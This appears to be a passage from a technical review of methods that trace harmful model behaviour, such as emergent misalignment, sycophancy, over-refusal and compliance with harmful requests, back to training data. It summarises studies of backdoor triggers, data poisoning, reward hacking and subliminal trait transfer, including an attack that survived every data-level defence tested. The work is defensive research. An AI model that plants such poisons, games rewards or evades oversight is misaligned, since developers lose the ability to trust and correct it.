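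Leaving out indirect influence can hide the cause of a behaviour. When Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to be less toxic, the toxic neurons' weights hardly changed, but earlier layers stopped activating them. A calculation restricted to those neurons would probably attribute little influence to the preference data, even though that data made the model less toxic. It would also underestimate the influence of the bad medical advice if that data worked mainly through earlier layers.

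A researcher can keep the probe on the neuron and take gradients over all the model's weights. If the weights do not interact, each score can then be split into a direct and an indirect part. In the example with two weights, document B's influence of 3.5 consists of 0.5 through the neuron and 3 through the earlier layer. Document A's influence of 0 consists of a direct part of 1 and an indirect part of −1. Direct influence is the right measure for finding what shaped the neuron's own weights, but finding out why the neuron is active in a harmful answer requires the total.

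### Measuring training steps directly

Another approach is to record how each training example changes each weight. An early experiment, described on an online forum, did this for three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia text. The records took up 882 gigabytes, and were searched for words that were common in the examples behind the largest changes. Large changes to one hidden neuron came from text with words such as "season", "league" and "game". Setting that neuron to zero changed about 14% of the predictions involving "season".

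The strongest result was for "war", where 56% of the relevant predictions changed, but the unit there seems to have been an entry in the MLP's output rather than a hidden neuron. Activations alone had not singled out either unit. The method worked much less well in the early layers, where ablating one unit changed predictions of 330 tokens, only eight of which the method had identified from the training data. The experiment did not include retraining a model without the relevant examples, so it shows that weight changes can hint at a unit's role but does not establish which text the unit depended on.

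Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, simulated single training steps to study refusal in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Their units were 75 SAE features that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from the features' activations:

predicted refusal = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + … + c_75 f_75

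The coefficient c_j indicates how strongly feature j is associated with refusal. The team took 200 fine-tuning examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they updated the whole model by one step and estimated how the coefficients would change. A coefficient can change because the features respond differently to the same prompts or because the model becomes more likely to refuse them, and the method separates these two causes. Since the step updates every layer, the method includes indirect influence, but it ignores the Hessian and the effects of training on many examples in succession.

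Some training examples affected features that had little to do with their subject. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog made a feature for violent scenes more associated with refusal, as expected, but it also pushed features for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and a feature for copyright requests towards compliance. A developer could use such results to find examples that might make a model refuse too much.

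The formula captures only a small part of what determines whether the model refuses. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 68.0% of the time. Its margin over this baseline was larger on a balanced set of harmful requests, at 63.9% against 50%. A training example might influence refusal in ways that these 75 features miss.

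Habibi and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with and without examples whose main effects seemed misplaced. Training on all 200 examples gave 79.5% accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Removing examples by an automatic rule gave 80.0%, and removing only those that a person also judged misplaced gave 84.0%. All three fine-tuned versions scored below the original model's 85.0% because they refused too many harmless requests. The test used 200 prompts, so the gain from 79.5% to 84.0% amounts to nine answers. The experiment used one random seed and did not compare these results with removing random examples. The smaller training sets also had a different balance of refusals and helpful answers, which could explain some or all of the gain.

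### Whether the estimates are accurate

A unit-level score is useful only if influence functions work in large models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, concluded that they mostly do not. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of harmless answers and 20 harmful ones, then checked whether the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. The results for Llama 2 follow.

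| Method | 20 harmful examples out of 40 | 20 harmful examples out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of gradients | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of activations | 97.5% | 97.7% |

None of the influence methods beat chance on the larger mixture, where an example picked at random would be harmful 8% of the time. For an answer about insider trading, DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper first. Comparing the model's activations on the answer with its activations on a training example worked far better. The harmful examples did matter as a group, because fine-tuning on harmless answers alone left the model's safety training almost intact.

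Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the constant added to the curvatures may be so large compared with them that the Hessian has almost no effect, which would explain why methods with and without it gave similar results. The second is that fine-tuning may not reach a stable minimum. The third is that changes in weights do not track changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests.

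The third explanation is the weakest. An influence score includes the gradient of the behaviour, so it depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance. Two moves of the same distance can have opposite effects on f.

The choice of f may explain some of the failure. The team used the loss on one complete answer, which depends on the answer's format and wording as well as its harmfulness. The answer about insider trading and the example about recycling were both numbered lists. Measuring influence on a unit that responds to harmful intent might avoid this problem, and Kowal and colleagues did better by measuring influence on a concept direction. The team also did not test EK-FAC, which makes better use of the Hessian than a plain dot product of gradients.

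*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested influence functions against pre-training from scratch. The researchers trained models like GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. In one test, a model should find "The boy hurt himself" more likely than "The boy hurt herself". They kept the test sentences that the model trained on all the data got right and the filtered model got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference, apart from random variation between training runs. They then counted how many of the ten sentences that influence functions ranked highest for each test had been removed.

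The best influence method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", about 51% for two other constructions, and 30% for words like "himself". For facts, it reached at most 35% in a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% in one trained on Wikipedia. Keyword search scored 100% for words like "himself", because they are easy to match, but did not beat the best influence method on anything else.

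Some of the apparent errors were relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself", even though it doesn't contain that construction. For facts, 66% of the top sentences in one analysis mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives more weight to a single name in a short text.

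They also compared ranking training examples by their influence on the correct sentence with ranking them by the difference between their influence on the correct and incorrect sentences. For "himself" and for words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative, only the difference worked well. This suggests that a researcher studying a harmful answer should compare it with a harmless answer to the same prompt.

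These results support influence functions more than those of Li and colleagues do, but they concern grammar and facts in small models, with a single random seed. The calculations also used the weights of the whole model. A calculation restricted to one neuron would have the same errors and would also leave out indirect influence.

Using the Hessian helped in this study, where a plain comparison of gradients was consistently the weakest method. Sindlinger and colleagues left out EK-FAC's final correction because it made no clear difference. The resulting method, K-FAC, was the best for grammar, while TrackStar, the gradient-based method that Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues had used to trace facts, was slightly better for facts.

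Two newer methods, MAGIC and SOURCE, are meant to improve accuracy by following how training changes the weights over many steps, instead of assuming that training has reached a minimum. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, these methods could match the effect of removing an example more closely, but are hard to use with many test sentences. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) compresses the gradients to save storage, while keeping a correction for curvature.

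That study uses a stricter test than checking whether the top examples look relevant. It uses GPT-2 models fine-tuned on 100 random halves of a dataset, adds up the influence scores of the examples in each half, and checks whether the totals correctly predict how the models rank by loss on new text. A similar test could check the scores for a neuron, using its activation or direct effect in place of the loss. This would be practical for fine-tuning data, where each of the 100 runs is short, but not for the pre-training of a large model.

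## Tracing behaviour to fine-tuning examples

A developer who fine-tunes a model knows exactly which examples it used and can usually repeat the training. Paulo and colleagues had 5,900 examples of bad career advice, few enough to make repeated retraining practical. Outsiders can do the same with some open models. Ai2 publishes the preference data for its OLMo models, the training recipes, and saved versions from between the training stages (Ai2, 2026).

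Researchers who planted the bad examples themselves can count how many a method ranks near the top. They can also remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer. The two checks can give different results. In a half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice, the WildGuard classifier rated a random bad example as more harmful than a random good one 99.98% of the time. Paulo and colleagues' influence scores ranked the bad example higher only 91.7% of the time, yet removing examples by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as removing them by WildGuard rating. Some bad examples evidently affect a model's behaviour more than others, and retraining is the only way to find out which.

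### Comparing a training answer with the model's own

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that represents a character trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). It is the difference between the model's average activations on answers with the trait and answers without it. A researcher needs only a plain-language description of the trait to compute one, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

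Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also used them to screen fine-tuning data. Kowal and colleagues give the score as

projection difference = v·h(training answer) − v·h(model's own answer)

where v is the persona vector and h is the model's activation on the prompt followed by that answer. Suppose two training answers have projections of 3.0 and 1.5 on the "evil" direction, and the model's own answers to the same prompts have projections of 2.8 and 0.1. The differences are 0.2 and 1.4, so the second example ranks higher even though its answer is milder. The first would probably teach the model little, because the model already answers that way.

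The calculation uses the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it. However, having the model write its own answers makes scoring take about two and a half times as long as using the dot product for the training answer alone.

Kowal and colleagues tested the score on four datasets: bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme political opinions and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half the answers in each dataset were sound. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, removed the examples that each method ranked highest or lowest, and retrained. For the "evil" trait in Qwen, the projection scores did better than ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions. On the maths mistakes, which do not resemble malice, the simple dot product sometimes failed completely and the projection difference was less reliable than influence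 functions.

The projection difference worked best for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own answers would pick out the examples that made it more sycophantic.

A persona vector may also depend on the character the model is playing when researchers extract it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait differently under different personas, which affects both steering and detection. A vector taken from the ordinary assistant might therefore work less well on training answers written in a villain's voice.

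### Measuring influence on a concept

Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues' own method, applies the influence formula to v·h, so unlike a projection, it accounts for how training on an example would change the weights. Because the team calculates v·h on the fine-tuned model's answers that a judge model rates most "evil", the method can only be used after training.

The projection difference is a simplified version of Concept Influence. It ignores the curvature of the loss and the way the weights connect the training example to the test answer. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. If that gradient is roughly proportional to the difference between the training answer's activation and that of the model's own answer, the result is the projection difference. The information lost in this simplification may be what the method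 needed for the maths mistakes.

Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, and training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make Qwen more "evil" than training on all the examples. With insecure code, Qwen's "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times higher after training on the selected examples. Part of this increase may come from leaving out the sound answers, which made up half of the data.

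Paulo and colleagues' datasets avoid this problem because every example is bad. Training on one selected 5% of the examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, compared with 20% for another 5%. When they divided the data into ten equal groups by influence score, training on higher-scoring groups generally produced more misalignment across the whole range.

Using a concept also changes which kinds of training example rank highly. Kowal and colleagues looked at an answer in which a fine-tuned Qwen recommended a weapon for taking revenge and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. They grouped the training examples by which SAE features each one activated. Groups about legal terms, tax relief and food ranked highly under ordinary influence functions, whereas groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime ranked highly under Concept Influence.

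Paulo and colleagues' method also avoids matching a single answer's wording, but it needs no internal unit. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its alignment score was from the average for that question. This largely cancels out anything the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. Kowal and colleagues' version of ordinary influence functions used at most the five most "evil" answers, without this contrast, so it may have been a weaker baseline than necessary.

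The advantage of Concept Influence was also less clear on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simple dot product rated safest gave the best result, with the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the team kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10%. All these "evil" scores are close to the bottom of a 100-point scale.

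### A harmful habit from preference training

In those experiments, the researchers chose the trait in advance and, in most of them, planted the bad examples. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri instead investigated a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2 7B had learned by accident. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* is the web version of their 2026 paper.

OLMo 2 refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both before and after preference training. If the request ends with "(no more than 50 words)", the model still refuses before preference training but complies 95% of the time afterwards. Instructions about length or format had a similar effect on other harmful requests.

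To find a direction for this habit, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests. They kept the 150 for which the only harmful answers came from the later model when the request included a formatting instruction. They then ran both models' answers through the earlier model and subtracted the activation on the earlier model's answer from the activation on the later model's. The average of the 150 differences is the direction v. With this direction, they scored each preference pair by

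score = cos(v, h(accepted answer) − h(rejected answer))

A high score means the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in the same way the later model's answers differ from the earlier model's. As a check, steering the earlier model with v made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the request included a formatting instruction, so the direction seems fairly specific to the habit.

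In the highest-scoring pairs, the prompt asked for something crude, explicit or insulting, often with detailed instructions about style, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. GPT-4o had chosen the accepted answers by grading responses from several models, so this preference for compliance probably came from how it weighed following instructions against safety.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the preference training. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63% on 120 real user prompts of this type. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced them by 78%, but slightly lowered the model's score on maths problems. Both changes made the model refuse harmless requests a little more often.

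The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing every pair that included an answer from any of four of the 20 language models that wrote the data. If all 20 had written equal numbers of answers, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for removing the top 30,000.

They also ranked the pairs by using GPT-5 mini to judge how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one, and by using LESS, a gradient method, to find pairs whose gradients resembled those of the harmful behaviour. The activation difference worked best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives outperformed it when they removed the smallest number they tried. Once they had the direction, scoring all the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for GPT-5 mini.

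A similar calculation can predict changes before training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in OLMo 3 7B became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training. The activation differences between accepted and rejected answers predicted how values would change in preference training, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

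### Looking for changes nobody expected

A direction for a known behaviour helps only a developer who already knows what has gone wrong. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a whole dictionary of SAE features. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs made for OLMo 3.

Researchers grouped features that tend to be active together and measured whether each group was more active on accepted or rejected answers. They used this to predict how preference training would change the features in the model's answers. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between groups (an R² of 0.9), while predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The predictions and the outcomes use the same features, so the 90% does not measure how well the features describe what a reader would notice.

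The method found behaviour that few people would think to test. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the trained model flattered users who sent nonsensical physics theories and invented links when asked for resources on sensitive topics. It also became enthusiastic about a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The researchers traced these changes to clusters of preference pairs, but changing the data or training only partly corrected the flattery and the invented links.

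Kowal and colleagues tried something similar on a tiny model with a backdoor. They compared crosscoders trained before and after the backdoor fine-tuning, picked out features that seemed new, and ranked the training examples by their influence on those features. Most of the backdoor examples ranked near the top, although the method used no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

A language model could probably find the fish stories in Dolci if someone described them to it. Internal features help here because they can suggest what to look for.

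### Matching examples by activations and gradients

Representation gradient tracing searches for training examples that resemble a given bad answer inside the model. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) join two vectors into a signature for each example. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which gives the direction in which the activation would have to change to make that answer more likely. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the bad answer.

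The researchers hid three kinds of bad examples in ordinary fine-tuning data: answers to harmful requests, a backdoor triggered by the letters "TY", and false statements that replaced silver's chemical symbol, Ag, with sodium's, Na. These are the shares of planted examples among the top 100 for Llama 2 7B.

| Planted examples | Random ranking | Best of the gradient methods | Representation gradient tracing |
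|---|---|---|---|
| 250 harmful answers in 5,000 | 5% | 42.5% | 99.6% |
| 250 backdoor examples in 5,000 | 5% | 8.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 false statements in 1,000 | 10% | 39.1% | 93.9% |

The method also needs little compute when fine-tuning changes every weight, because it never stores a gradient for the weights. For a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, it took 0.43 hours, compared with 140 hours for LESS.

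Li and colleagues find the important words in a training example by comparing the gradients at each of its tokens with the gradients over the whole bad answer. When the model wrongly gave "Na" as the element with atomic number 47, the method highlighted "Na" in a training answer about Roman silver coins.

Li and colleagues describe this token as the direct cause of the error, but their evidence does not establish that. The score measures similarity, and in their main experiments they did not remove the highlighted examples and retrain the model. They compared their method only with others that use weight gradients, so the experiments also do not show whether it is better than reading the data. A text search for "TY" or "Na" would have found many of the planted examples. In the team's earlier tests on Llama 2, comparing activations alone ranked a harmful example first almost every time. They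 report that using activations and gradients together works better than using either alone, but most of the benefit on harmful data may come from the activations.

### Methods that only read the data

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that compares attribution methods with simpler alternatives. In one test, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A method scores 1 if it ranks every unsafe example above every safe one. Activation similarity scored 0.989 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.827 for WildGuard and 0.627 for LESS.

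They then added safe refusals of toxic requests to the ordinary conversations, as developers often do. Activation similarity's score fell to 0.585 and LESS's to 0.372, while WildGuard's hardly changed, at 0.817. The attribution methods confused refusals with unsafe answers, probably because both follow toxic requests. This casts doubt on the near-perfect results for representation gradient tracing, since half of its signature comes from the prompt. The activation difference should be less vulnerable because it compares two answers to the same prompt.

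Keyword search did worse when Jiao and colleagues looked for the source of a false fact. They replaced names in the training data with related ones, such as Microsoft with Google, so that the relevant examples shared fewer words with the test question. With Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search found 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50 results, while activation similarity and gradient similarity each found about 63%.

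Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives the most direct comparison of methods on emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The probe in the table is a direction that separates answers that show the behaviour from those that don't, and the activation shift is a variant of Xiao and Aranguri's method.

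| Method | Risky examples removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was almost perfect. Influence functions removed more risky examples than the activation shift but reduced misalignment much less, so counting the planted examples removed is again misleading.

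The judge in the OLMo 2 study had a harder task than identifying risky financial advice, which is easy to describe. It scored toxicity in general, whereas the behaviour involved harmful requests with formatting instructions. Asking it to also consider instruction-following did not help.

A more basic limitation of a judge is that it ranks examples the same way whichever model a developer plans to train. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ between models. On bad career and educational advice, the rankings for two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas rankings for the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo 3's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models was generally less effective than using OLMo 3's own scores. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate the examples for qualities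 such as wrongness, potential harm and overconfidence, and found that choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

This is good evidence for using the model to judge its training data, but Paulo and colleagues did not need any particular internal unit. The stronger reasons for using a unit are that it takes less compute and can help find unexpected behaviour. A developer who already suspects that a few thousand examples contain bad advice should probably start with a judge model. For hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, a direction takes much less compute to apply, and a judge model can then evaluate the highest-ranked pairs.

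### What neurons would add

None of these methods ranks examples by a single neuron. Persona vectors and activation differences are directions, Concept Influence uses directions or learned features, and representation gradient tracing uses the whole activation vector.

Neurons could help explain a score. In Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, each neuron adds a_i w_i to the residual stream, so the projection difference splits exactly into

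projection difference = sum over neurons of (a_i − a_i′)(v·w_i) + remainder

where a_i is neuron i's average activation on the training answer and a_i′ is its average on the model's own answer. The remainder comes from attention and from the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Suppose an example has a projection difference of 1.4. A neuron whose average activation is 2.5 on the training answer and 0.5 on the model's own, with v·w_i equal to 0.3, accounts for 0.6 of it.

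Two examples might get the same "evil" score from different neurons, perhaps neurons for insults in one example and for dangerous doses in the other. A developer who could see this difference could remove one kind of example and keep the other. Breaking the score down by neuron needs no extra runs of the model, but it explains only why an example scores highly. Showing that the example affects the trained model still requires retraining.

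Replacing the direction with one neuron would probably lose too much. Yang and colleagues found that preference training reduced toxicity mostly through small changes in a very large number of neurons. If OLMo 2's habit arose in the same way, any one neuron would account for little of it. Unrelated examples would also score highly on a polysemantic neuron.

The closest existing methods use many neurons at once to choose data that improves a model's abilities. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection In Instruction Tuning For Large Language Models* (2026) presents NAIT, which favours examples whose neuron activation patterns resemble the pattern for a target ability. *Support or Magnitude?* (2026) compares NAIT with other neuron-based scores for choosing 30,000 training examples. A developer could reverse NAIT by using misaligned answers as the target and discarding the examples that match. This might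 confuse refusals with unsafe answers, as activation similarity did in Jiao and colleagues' test. The target should therefore probably be the difference in activations between misaligned and sound answers to the same prompts.

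## Behaviour that no small set of documents explains

A ranking of training examples is useful if each example has its own effect, which a researcher could confirm by removing that example. For some behaviours this isn't true, because other examples may substitute for the removed one, an example's effect may depend on the rest of the data, or the behaviour may come from faint patterns spread over thousands of examples. Full access to the model and its data would not solve this, because the effect comes from a collection of examples rather than any single one.

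### Examples that can replace each other

Suppose a fine-tuning set contains examples A and B. Training on either or both gives a misalignment rate of 20%, and training on neither gives 0%. Removing only one example leaves the rate at 20% because the other is still there. Leave-one-out attribution, which scores each example by the effect of removing it alone, therefore gives both a score of zero, even though removing both would bring the rate down to 0%.

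The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, also takes smaller training sets into account. Imagine adding the examples one at a time in a random order. Each gets credit for the change in the rate when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

value of A = average of (rate with A and the examples before it − rate with only the examples before it)

Two examples, A and B, can be added in two orders. In either order, the first example raises the rate from 0% to 20% and is credited with 20 percentage points, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, A and B each have a value of 10 points, and these values add up to the full effect of 20.

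Shapley values always add up in this way, but they do not predict what a deletion will do. Deleting A would not change the misalignment rate, even though A's value is 10 points, half the total. The values also depend on how many duplicates the data contains. If someone adds nine more copies of A, each of the 11 examples gets 20/11, or about 1.8 points, so B's value drops from 10 to 1.8 although B has not changed. With 1,000 interchangeable examples, each would get 0.02 points and all of them would tie in the ranking.

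Computing exact Shapley values requires training a model on every possible subset of the data, or four models for two examples and over a million for 20. Researchers can instead estimate the values from a sample of subsets. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) reports that such methods commonly need thousands of trained models, though a newer one called TRAK needs only tens.

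Influence functions have the same weakness as leave-one-out, because they estimate the effect of slightly changing one example's weight while everything else stays the same. Researchers usually score a group by adding its members' scores. If A and B both score zero, the pair also scores zero, even though removing both would eliminate the behaviour.

Real training data is very redundant. Removing a random fifth of the bad career advice hardly affected Paulo and colleagues' model. In pre-training, attention heads that copy patterns still formed after Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples. When Engels and Nanda dropped small sets of prompts from Gemini's fine-tuning, the unwanted traits remained, but having a different teacher model answer those same prompts removed them. Presumably, deleting the prompts left enough other examples to teach the trait, whereas the new answers taught the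 model to behave differently. A few examples can therefore suppress a trait even if they were not its only source.

### When clean data changes what other examples teach

Examples that have no effect separately can also have a large effect together. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with "poisoned" examples, which are meant to induce some trait and all contain a trigger, such as a user's name. The clean examples are of the same kind but have neither the trigger nor the trait.

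In one experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that Qwen had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for just as long on the 5,000 Michael lists alone still produced no German.

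The same thing happened with misalignment. The poisoned examples were reward hacks, answers that exploit the stated grading criterion instead of doing the task well. Each came with an inoculation prompt, an explicit request for the bad behaviour, meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the request and behave well otherwise. The prompt stated that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were Qwen's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary assistant prompt.

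After training on 970 poisoned examples, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. The model had seen a fifth as many reward hacks and was more than twice as misaligned. Under the ordinary prompt its rate was 4.5%, so a standard safety test would probably have missed the change. (These are averages of three runs, each measured at its highest rate under the inoculation prompt, which probably makes the rates under that prompt somewhat too high.)

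Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned list involves both the task of continuing numbers and the name Michael, so the data does not show which of them goes with German. Let t be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task and s the share it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned examples, and n_c clean ones that match them in everything but the trigger and the trait, the regression amounts to minimising

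n_p(1 − t − s)² + (a + n_c)t² + cs²

The first term is small when t and s together account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The clean examples push t towards zero, because they contain the task without the trait. The constants a and c penalise changes to the original model. The task is a much larger feature of each example than a single name, so the model can attribute the trait to it with a smaller change, which makes a much smaller than c. Solving for s gives

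s = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

An ordinary question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so s is the share of the trait that appears in the answer. The team uses a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative constants. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, t is 0.96 and s is 0.03, so the model associates German with number lists and answers Michael in English. Adding 100,000 clean examples lowers t to 0.01 and raises s to 0.76.

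The formula multiplies n_c by a number between 0 and 1 when the clean data resembles the poisoned data less closely. This fits the results of changing the clean data in the reward-hacking experiment. The misalignment rate was 15.7% with Qwen's own answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with maths word problems. Removing the names from the number lists eliminated the German answers, as the model also predicts.

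Contrary to the regression formula, Gemma 3 4B learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. Their language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often clean data helps a poison work in practice.

The table shows that interaction affects attribution scores in the opposite way to redundancy. The first column of results is for the earlier example. In the second, A stands for the poisoned lists and B for the clean lists.

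| Training data | A and B interchangeable | A poisoned, B clean |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Only A | 20% | 0% |
| Only B | 20% | 0% |
| Both | 20% | 72% |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 points | 72 points |
| Shapley value of each | 10 points | 36 points |

Leave-one-out now counts the full effect twice. The Shapley value divides it equally in both columns, although a developer would have to remove both A and B in one case and only one of them in the other. Either removal would solve the German problem. Nothing in the scores justifies blaming the poisoned lists over the clean ones, and people do so because they know how the data was made.

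Redundancy and interaction can also occur together. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen began to learn the habit from about 500 poisoned lists, so removing a few hundred of the original 5,000 would probably have changed little.

Ranking training data by how strongly it activates an internal unit does not solve this problem. A feature for German or for villains is unlikely to be active on a clean list of numbers, so the ranking would miss half of the cause. Testing a dataset by itself is also less conclusive than it seems. The human-written pages that did not cause coherent misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiments might cause it as part of a different mixture.

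### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The German experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes traits to a student through data unrelated to those traits. In the main experiments of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud et al., 2026), a teacher that favoured owls or was broadly misaligned wrote only sequences of numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired the teacher's trait.

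The effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share the same base model, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. The signal therefore depends on how the numbers change the student's weights, rather than on a hidden meaning that any reader could in principle decode, so a judge model that only reads the data can't detect it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that, in two open models, adding a single vector to the activations closely reproduced the effect of the teacher's system prompt, and that the student's behaviour came from learning a similar vector during fine-tuning. A researcher could therefore trace the behaviour to a unit inside the model and still have no particular documents to attribute it to. The unit here is a direction in activation space, and the experiments don't show that any single neuron carries the trait.

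In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) report a preliminary experiment that used no teacher. They trained models to predict lists of random numbers from 0 to 999 and estimated how strongly each number pushed the model towards naming a certain animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. They then retrained from scratch on the same lists, leaving some numbers out of the loss. Choosing those numbers by their estimated influence changed which animal the model named.

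Influence scores picked out numbers that mattered, but the numbers that worked best varied between models, even between runs of the same training recipe with a different random seed or data order. "The model likes elephants because it trained on 713" could be true of one run and false of the next. This kind of attribution explains very little, though it can help someone control a training run.

Traits also pass between models through ordinary text. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy transferred negative emotion, blackmail in a test scenario and political censorship from one model to another by training the second model on the first model's answers. Filtering out the answers that obviously showed the trait did not reliably stop the transfer. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) turned subliminal learning into an attack that works between different models.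 The attack survived all 11 of the data-level defences tested, including having another model paraphrase every example.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses the Phantom Transfer data to test whether a researcher can discover such a trait without knowing what to look for. The data includes answers from a poisoned teacher and from a clean one. The paper's method, GradDiff, uses differences in gradients, which reflect both an answer's content and how training on that answer would change the model. The paper reports that GradDiff can identify the hidden trait without supervision.

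GradDiff recovers the subject of the trait, not a list of the answers responsible for it. Knowing the trait still helps a great deal, because a developer can then write a test for it and measure whether removing or replacing some of the data weakens it. But the researchers had a clean version of the dataset for comparison, which a developer with a suspicious dataset will rarely have. The method also still needs to be tested on traits that nobody planted.

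*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for a hidden trait by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. It calculates how each dataset would change the model's weights, then averages these changes while giving less weight to directions in which the datasets disagree:

estimated trait direction = S⁻¹ × average change

The matrix S measures the disagreement. Suppose three datasets would each move the model by 0.2 along one direction, and by 3, −1 and −0.5 along another. The averages are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second direction looks more important. Dividing each average by the variance along its direction, where the variance is set to at least 0.01, gives 20 and about 0.16, so the consistent direction now scores much higher.

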